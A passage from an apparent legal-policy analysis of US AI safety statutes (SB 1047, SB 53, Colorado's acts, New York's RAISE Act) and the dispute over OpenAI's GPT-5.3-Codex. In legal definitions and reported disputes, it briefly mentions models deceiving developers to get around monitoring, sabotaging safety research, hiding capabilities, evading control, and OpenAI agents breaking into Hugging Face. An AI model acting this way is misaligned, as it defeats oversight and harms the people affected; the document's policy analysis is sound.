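The bill imposed most of its duty of care through the safety protocol. The developer had to write down protections that would satisfy the duty if they worked, describe them objectively enough for an outsider to check, and then follow them. But section 22603(a)(8) also required it to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures". If an engineer noticed a hazard that the protocol did not cover, following the protocol would not have excused the company for ignoring it. The bill's successors, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, contain no equivalent requirement.

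### Audits, lawsuits and penalties

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with secrets removed. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. Auditors could have checked fairly easily whether a company followed its protocol, but few would have been equipped to judge whether the protocol itself met the standard of reasonable care.

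Enforcement belonged to the Attorney General, who could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, damages or both. Civil penalties were available only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without causing such harm or threat would have faced a court order and perhaps legal fees, but no fine.

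The bill capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training computation, those caps are $10 million and $30 million. Computing cost is a practical basis for a cap because it grows with the size of the model and outsiders can estimate it, but it is unrelated to the size of the harm. A company that saved $15 million by cutting safety work on that model would still have been $5 million better off after paying the maximum first penalty. The EU's cap for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

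Damages might have filled the gap, because the Attorney General could recover both "monetary damages" and punitive damages. The bill did not explain whose losses these damages would cover or how a court should calculate them. If the harm could exceed the value of the company responsible, the power to get an injunction in time is probably more useful than either kind of damages.

### Working Learned Hand's formula

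A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have turned to the inequality from *Carroll Towing*, which compares the burden of a precaution with the accident costs it avoids. Suppose that a $5 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.01) × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

which is twice the cost of the test, so a careful developer runs it. Now suppose that the test would cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. The saving is only $1 million, and a developer can decline to run the test without being careless.

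The test halves the risk in both cases, so the outcome of each depends on whether the risk the developer started with was above or below 1%. An engineer could be quite confident that a test would catch half of the dangerous failures but have no idea whether the starting chance of disaster was 2% or 0.2%.

Past experience gives courts little help in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of such catastrophes to count, as there is of lost barges in shipping. Suppose that developers release 30 comparable models and none causes a disaster. The chance of that outcome is about 94% if the risk is 0.2% per model, and about 55% if the risk is 2%. A clean record should therefore move a judge somewhat towards the lower figure, but it can't settle a dispute between two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

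The size of the loss is uncertain too. Federal transport regulators in the United States value a life saved at roughly $13 million when comparing costs and benefits. At that rate, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would be a loss of $13 billion, and cutting its probability from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth $13 million. The developer would therefore have to run the $5 million test that it could skip in the earlier calculation.

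Courts seldom do this arithmetic. They usually ask the claimant to identify a specific precaution that the defendant left out, then consider whether a reasonable person would have taken it. SB 1047 required courts to consider four factors that can be assessed without estimating a probability: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All of these were "relevant but not conclusive".

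These factors would have made ordinary cases much easier, but they would have helped less where every developer was equally lax, since a poor protocol looks adequate beside other poor ones. A court that wants to find a whole industry careless, as the judges did with the tugboats, has to go back to the probability of harm and the size of the loss.

A drafter can't supply the missing number, but she can decide what developers must do without it. She could name precautions that developers must take whatever the estimated risk. She could also require a developer to plan for the higher end of the range of credible estimates. That would restore part of what "reasonable assurance" did, while leaving courts with a standard they know how to apply.

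### Whether a vague duty makes companies too careful

Critics of a duty of reasonable care usually complain that nobody knows what it requires. In American courts this can be a constitutional argument, because a law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids violates due process. The argument has usually failed against standards of this type. The Supreme Court upheld a criminal statute that depended on reasonableness in *Nash v. United States* (1913), and in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) it said that the vagueness test is less strict for economic regulation and for laws with only civil penalties. A federal court in Colorado nearly had to apply this case law to an AI statute in 2026, but the legislature replaced the statute first.

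The practical complaint, that the duty may leave a company unsure whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on safety, is harder to dismiss than the constitutional one. Critics say that the company will overspend, or give up useful research, to be safe. Richard Craswell and John Calfee, American scholars of law and economics, modelled this problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) and found that uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little.

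When a company cannot predict how much care a court will require, taking extra care makes an accident less likely or less harmful and also makes the court less likely to hold the company liable. The second effect gives the company a reason to do more than the law requires. But a careless company may escape liability, because the court may require little care or never hear the case, and that gives the company a reason to do less.

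A simplified version with invented figures shows how the balance shifts. Let a developer spend *x* million dollars on safety, and let the expected harm be 100/*x* million. Society does best if the developer spends $10 million, which makes the total cost $20 million. A court will make the developer pay for the harm if it spent less than the required amount, and the developer thinks that every amount within a certain range around $10 million is equally likely. It chooses *x* to minimise

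*x* + *q* × *F*(*x*) × 100/*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that the required amount turns out to be higher than *x*, and *q* is the chance that a harm leads to a judgment at all.

| What the developer believes the court will require | Spending if every harm reaches judgment (*q* = 1) | Spending if half do (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $8–12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
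| $5–15 million | $12.2 million | $8.7 million |
| $0–20 million | $10 million | $7.1 million |

The developer spends a little too much on care when the uncertainty is small, because an extra $2 million fully protects it from liability. If the uncertainty is large and enforcement is patchy, it spends too little, because it can't afford enough care to protect itself and has a fair chance of escaping liability anyway. Both patterns follow from Craswell and Calfee's analysis.

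This complicates the arguments of both sides in the debate over SB 1047. Critics who said that nobody could know what the duty required were describing the bottom rows of the table, where the more likely problem is carelessness. Supporters who said that courts had long experience of reasonable care were describing the second row, where the model predicts some overspending. For catastrophic AI risk, the bottom rows look closer to the truth because estimates of its probability differ so much. The model assumes that companies minimise expected cost and could pay any judgment. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has even less reason to take care than the table suggests.

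Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith, in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018), tested vague and detailed instructions by asking participants to edit a document. Their eight groups differed in whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether participants expected somebody to review the work. Because participants could do more or less editing of different kinds, the researchers could measure how well they did the job separately from whether they followed the instructions. Detailed instructions led to better performance than a vague standard.

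In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a lease. The preparers could put it on the balance sheet as a debt or keep it off, which makes a company look healthier. American rules at the time set a numerical cut-off for such cases at 75% of the asset's useful life. The researchers compared a more precise standard with a less precise one, under strong and weak audit committees. Preparers working under the less precise standard were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet, seemingly in part because they worried that regulators and courts would second-guess them.

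The two results are compatible. The editors had no motive to cut corners and lacked information about what a good edit was, so detail helped them. The accountants already understood leases well, and a bright-line rule mainly showed them how far they could go. AI developers resemble both groups. They know their models better than any regulator does and have commercial reasons to go as far as a rule allows, but on questions such as how much testing for biological risk is enough, they often need guidance as much as the editors did. Neither experiment involved decisions worth billions of dollars, so the results are evidence of the direction of an effect but little evidence of its size.

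### Chilled research and hindsight

Opponents also said that the bill would slow research. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that it would hurt academics and open-source developers in particular, because a company that could be held responsible for what others did with its model would stop sharing it.

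The cost thresholds address much of this concern. No university was spending $100 million on training a model, and the release ban did not apply to use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. But Li's argument was partly about the models academics receive from others. A company that publishes the weights of a model, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled, yet the developer still owed a duty of care against harms that other copies might enable. Some companies would probably have kept their largest models closed as a result. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous those models were, and that probability is unknown. Nobody can measure the bill's chilling effect because it never became law.

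The complaint about hindsight has better evidence. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Some had to decide beforehand whether the precaution was worth taking, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others were told that a flood had happened and had to judge whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution, and 57% said it had. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

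A developer whose model has just contributed to a mass-casualty attack can expect the same treatment or worse. SB 1047 offered some protection, because the developer's test records and published protocol would have shown the court what the developer knew at the time. Injunctions are a better answer where they are available, because a judge who rules before any harm occurs has no hindsight to correct for. This is a reason to give the regulator stronger powers to act early, but the August amendments had weakened those powers.

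### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) raised only one of these objections, the risk to innovation, and did so briefly. He did not mention reasonable care or complain that the duty was vague. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly to who would owe the duty. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical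 analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The first point is a fair criticism, because the agency could not lower the $100 million floor. It gained some support three months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, a strong general-purpose model, at about $5.6 million. But this is a reason to widen the duty, which Newsom did not propose. The second point is stronger against the audits and paperwork than against the duty of care, which requires little where the risk is low. The two points are also in tension, because a law that judged each system by its deployment could not apply until someone deployed it, which is too late if the model has already been stolen.

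In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That fairly describes most of the text by length, but it understates the importance of the release ban and section 22603(a)(8), the parts that could have made a company do something it had not already chosen to do.

### What became of Colorado's duty of care

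Colorado went further than California and enacted a duty of reasonable care. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, which required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers, the businesses that use these systems to make decisions about people, owed a similar duty. Polis signed with reservations, and the National Law Review reported that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

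Colorado's drafting choices were almost the reverse of California's. The duty depended on what a system was for, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, not on the model's size. It covered one named harm, with no catch-all. The Attorney General enforced it, and developers had more help in showing that they had complied. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that followed specified provisions, many of them about disclosing information to deployers, was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the Attorney General proved otherwise.

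A presumption like this gives companies more certainty than California's list of relevant factors, but it risks treating paperwork as reasonable care. The wording in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was also circular, because the presumption protected a developer that had "complied with this section", and the section included the duty of reasonable care itself. A court would presumably have read this to mean the section's other requirements. A drafter copying the presumption should list those requirements by number.

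The duty was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was responsible for enforcing the law. Its complaint (xAI, 2026) quoted Weiser himself as saying that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises xAI's four constitutional claims. One was vagueness, and xAI included "reasonable care" among the terms it said the law had failed to define. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing only that the law violated equal protection by pushing companies to adjust their systems according to race and sex and by exempting efforts to increase diversity. This was an objection to the harm Colorado had chosen to address, and it would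 have applied in much the same way to a precise rule.

No court ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a joint request to hold off enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that alleged violations would carry no penalty until two weeks after a decision on an injunction, for which xAI had not yet filed its motion. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law. In CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive".

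The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), repeals the old provisions and contains no duty of reasonable care, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The old duty seems to have been law in Colorado since 30 June 2026, but it has had no effect because of the court's order and the Attorney General's promise not to enforce it, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports.

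From January, developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when an automated system is involved in a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human to reconsider, so far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the Attorney General can enforce these requirements. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts, if he thinks it can be fixed.

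The recruitment software described earlier rejects older applicants because of a flaw its developer never tested for. Under the 2024 act, the developer would probably have failed to take reasonable care. The new law requires it to disclose only *known* limitations and risks, which do not include a flaw it never looked for. A statute that replaces a duty of care with a duty of disclosure should therefore require developers to disclose what they ought to have known, or at least what they did not test.

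The applicant still has some protection, because ordinary discrimination law continues to apply. Under the new act, courts should divide the fault between developer and deployer, neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, and compliance with the act is no defence. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using recognised risk-management frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, even though the law no longer requires such care. Large companies with cautious lawyers may well do so, but they have lost one incentive, because the new law also removes the safe harbour for companies that follow such frameworks, as the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) points out.

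Complaints about vagueness continued after the repeal. The new obligations apply only where a system "materially influences" a decision, and the Attorney General's rules defining that phrase were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft's definition went beyond the statute. The Attorney General had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that he had not defined those words and that the promise would not bind him.

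## Requiring developers to follow their own safety plans

Instead of banning listed uses or imposing a general duty of care, a legislature can require developers to publish a plan for managing dangerous capabilities and to follow it. The developer, rather than the state, then sets the level of acceptable risk, and the state can penalise the developer for departing from it.

California adopted this design in SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York later rewrote the RAISE Act along the same lines. Before the final vote on SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "very light-touch" in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). According to the analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

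### Who needs a plan, and what goes in it

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large frontier developers need a safety plan, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework".

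Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained the most capable model in the world would not need a safety plan until the year after its sales passed $500 million. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

A large developer's plan must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

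- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying mitigations based on the results
- reviewing the tests and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the plan
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
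- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out the plan
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

The act lists the topics a safety plan must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. A company could write that it sees no need for outside testers, and that would arguably meet the requirement to describe its approach to using them.

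SB 53 also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own safety plan, and this requirement gives the law its real force. Several leading companies had published safety plans voluntarily before 2026. Breaking one could embarrass a company but would seldom have been illegal in itself.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow their safety plans. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed and why.

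### How a developer can change its plan

A large developer must review its plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act applies the same rules whether the change weakens or strengthens the plan.

The 30 days leave a gap between changing a plan and publishing the change. Suppose a company relaxes a testing requirement on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March that would have failed the old test, and publishes the new plan on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old plan still bound the company on 5 March because it was the published one, but the act doesn't settle the point. A drafter could settle it by providing that a change that weakens the plan takes effect only once the developer has published it.

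Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a developer can change a standard it sets for itself. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

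SB 53 was already in force, but it would not have prevented the change even if the scaling policy had been the plan that Anthropic was legally bound to follow. (Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 the previous December and kept the scaling policy as a voluntary one. A company can therefore make its boldest promises in a document that the statute may not reach.)

A serious argument for what Anthropic did is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But the same argument also supports an outside standard, which would bind the rivals too. A statute that lets each company set its own standard leaves all of them under the competitive pressure that made Anthropic's pledge hard to keep.

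### A closed definition of catastrophic risk

The plan has to deal only with "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
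- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 1047 would have covered the attack on passenger trains only through its catch-all. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the attack falls outside the definition no matter how many people it kills.

A more likely case is a criminal gang using a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks and write code to exploit them. If the gang picks the targets and supervises the attack, the model has probably acted with meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered mass casualties from such an attack if the model had given precise instructions for it.

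The item on evading control is much broader, covering anything a model does after it escapes, provided the harm is large enough. SB 53 therefore comes close to a general definition for loss of control, but it covers human misuse only for one family of weapons.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in share value does not count as damage to property. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but the act does not require it to review the list of harms.

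### Incident reports, false statements and fines

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. These incidents count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
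- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of these reports come too late to prevent the first injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights but has not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, one of several changes they made to address opposition. Only the category on deception provides a warning before harm occurs, and it depends on the developer detecting its own model's deception.

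Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office keeps these confidential.

The act separately forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their plans. Statements made honestly that were "reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt.

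A speaker has to meet both conditions of that exception. Suppose an executive announces that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. He believes it, but he has not looked at test results showing the opposite. He spoke in good faith but not reasonably, so the exception does not protect the company. SB 53 therefore contains a small duty of reasonable care, but it applies to what companies say about their models. The Legislature states in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires it.

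The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but the act does not explain how to count violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. A single fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a plan. If following the plan would delay a release and cost $20 million in sales, a company that looked only at the fine would break the plan unless it expected a court to find at least 20 violations.

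SB 53's section on fines also covers only *large* frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that concealed a critical safety incident would violate the act but could not be fined under it. A drafter who gives smaller companies duties should check that the penalty clause covers them.

### What New York took out of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The table compares that bill's text, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amending bill, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate.

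| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a plan | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Content of the plan | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if they worked | A detailed description of how the developer handles California's ten topics |
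| Safeguards | Duty to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Deployment | Ban on deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Test records | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | None |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
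| Cause of harm | The four kinds of weapon, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same list as California's |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower class of incidents |
| False statements | Banned if made knowingly | Banned if materially false or misleading, with California's good-faith exception |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
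| Injunctions | Available | Not mentioned |
| Duties under other laws | Preserved | Preserved |

S. 8828 repealed and replaced the entire original article. The new article omits the duty to have safeguards, the deployment ban, and the less conspicuous requirement that the protections in the plan be reasonable. The ten section headings in the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), match those in the amending bill.

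Summaries of the law can leave out the removal of the deployment ban, so it is easy to miss. Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: the revenue threshold, the smaller fines and the later start date. It fairly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but does not mention the ban's removal.

The ban would have been demanding because, like the release ban in SB 1047, it did not mention what the developer knew or how careful it had been. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed it under the heading "Strict Liability". That label slightly overstates the ban's strictness, because a court could still have weighed a model's benefits and the cost of making it safer when interpreting the word "unreasonable".

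Some of the amendments made the act broader. The original text counted harm caused by a person misusing a model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Catastrophic misuse is hardly ever probable, so this would have been a generous defence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended act drops this language. The ban on misleading statements also no longer requires proof that the company knew a statement was false. But the broader definition of harm now determines only what developers must plan for, report and speak truthfully about.

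By contrast, New York's amendments narrowed the incidents that developers must report, though they kept the 72-hour deadline. The original act covered the theft or escape of model weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act copies California's definition, which counts a theft only once it has led to death or bodily injury.

New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund it and must file ownership and contact details with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It would struggle to reintroduce a deployment ban by rule, because the act no longer contains a safety standard for such a rule to implement.

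### A hazard that the plan never mentions

Suppose a large developer has a detailed safety plan covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and follows it exactly. A week before release, an engineer finds that the model is very good at planning attacks on railways. A small group without technical training could use it to choose the track, tools and time that would kill the most passengers, but the company releases the model anyway.

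The company has published a plan on the ten topics and followed it. If its report on the model accurately describes the tests in the plan and makes no wider claim about safety, the report contains no false statement. No critical safety incident has occurred. The company has complied with SB 53, and would still comply after an attack, because this hazard falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

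The Attorney General has a stronger case if the plan omits a hazard that the act defines as a catastrophic risk. If the plan covered biological weapons but ignored radiological ones, he could argue that it was not a "compliant document", because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which include radiological weapons. Courts must also read the act liberally. The company would reply that it only had to describe its own approach. The Attorney General might win, but the remedy would be a fine of up to $1 million, with no order to keep the model off the market.

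The developer of the railway model would have faced more legal risk under SB 1047, because the bill's catch-all covered the harm and the developer had to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures. The original RAISE Act also left open what a developer had to do, but it limited "critical harm" to the four kinds of weapon and to autonomous crimes, so it would have covered the radiological hazard but not the railway one. For a general duty to cover unforeseen harms, the definition of harm has to be open as well.

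California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General even if their company has broken no rule, and the company may not retaliate. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, which again excludes the railway. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

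### The case for starting with plans

The best argument for SB 53 is that nobody could have written a good outside standard in 2025. Legislators did not know how much testing for biological risk was enough, and experts disagreed. The act's findings emphasise a "transparent evidence environment". If every large developer publishes its thresholds, tests and results, regulators can compare them and see which precautions are practical. A later statute can then require the best ones.

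Developers also know far more about their models than a state agency does. A regulator's list of compulsory tests would be designed for last year's models, whereas a company can revise its plan as soon as it discovers a new capability. And a specific promise is easier to enforce than a general duty. The Attorney General needs experts on what a reasonable developer would have done to show that a company was careless, but may need only the plan and the test log to show that it skipped a test it had promised to run.

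The published plans may also help people who sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. An injured person's lawyer could point to a precaution in three competitors' plans that the defendant left out.

Finally, a bill of this kind can become law. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, failed, but California's Senate passed his SB 53 by 37 votes to none before the Assembly amended it further. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Newsom signed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

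Legislators made concessions to pass the act, though. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, among other changes. Some of these cuts weakened the act even as a transparency law, because audits would have made the evidence more trustworthy and contractors often do the testing.

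### Why the design favours vague plans

When the law enforces only what a company has promised, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to 20 named tests before each release and runs 18. It has broken its plan twice and could face a fine of up to $2 million. A competitor commits to "testing that we consider appropriate" and runs five. It has probably complied, although it did much less testing.

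Developers also have a reputational reason to write detailed plans, since customers, employees and journalists can read them and may punish a company for a thin one. New York's requirement to describe the ten topics "in detail" should help a little. But a company's lawyers review its plan before publication, and their job is to remove promises that might be hard to keep. A law could reduce this problem by specifying a few tests that every plan must include, while leaving developers free to add more.

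*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects more generally to the lack of a substantive standard. It praises the original RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, because these provisions would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it. New York repealed these provisions four months after the paper came out.

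The group also wanted a federal agency to turn the best of industry's commitments into minimum standards. This seems the right answer to the argument that standards should wait for evidence. Waiting makes sense only if someone has the job of writing the standards once the evidence arrives. SB 53 gives nobody that job, though the Legislature can always pass another act.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposals, which would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen the security controls that keep models contained. Fortune (2026) reports that one expert suspects the proposals might also hold back competitors. The expert may be right. OpenAI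 could have put both measures in its own plan, so an amendment would mainly make other developers adopt them, which is also the purpose of a safety standard.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect, and the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence in the company's own plan. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, it was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might facilitate significant cyber harm.

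The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with this rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, which would mean the company had not followed its own plan.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were required only if a high cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this clarification in the safety report it published with the model. It added that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

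The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

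The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the wording. A company that finds an ambiguity in its safety plan should resolve it before a release that depends on it, and a clarification published on release day looks a lot like an amendment. If OpenAI's clarification was a material modification, SB 53 required the company to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. But a court might accept that the framework had always meant what OpenAI said it did, and outsiders can't easily check what its drafters intended.

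SB 53 has no rule for a safety plan that can reasonably be read in two ways. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislative drafter could borrow this idea by requiring a developer to follow the more protective reading of its plan. The good-faith exception does not settle which reading applies, because it covers what a company says about its compliance. A company that misreads its plan in good faith may escape liability for saying it complied, but it has still failed to follow the plan.

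Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When the Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

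### What audits can add

An independent auditor could have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before the release. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. Legislators have addressed audits in other bills, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 and SB 813.

AB 1405, as Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, focused on auditors. It would have required them to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. Such rules matter because the company being audited usually pays the auditor, who wants to be hired again.

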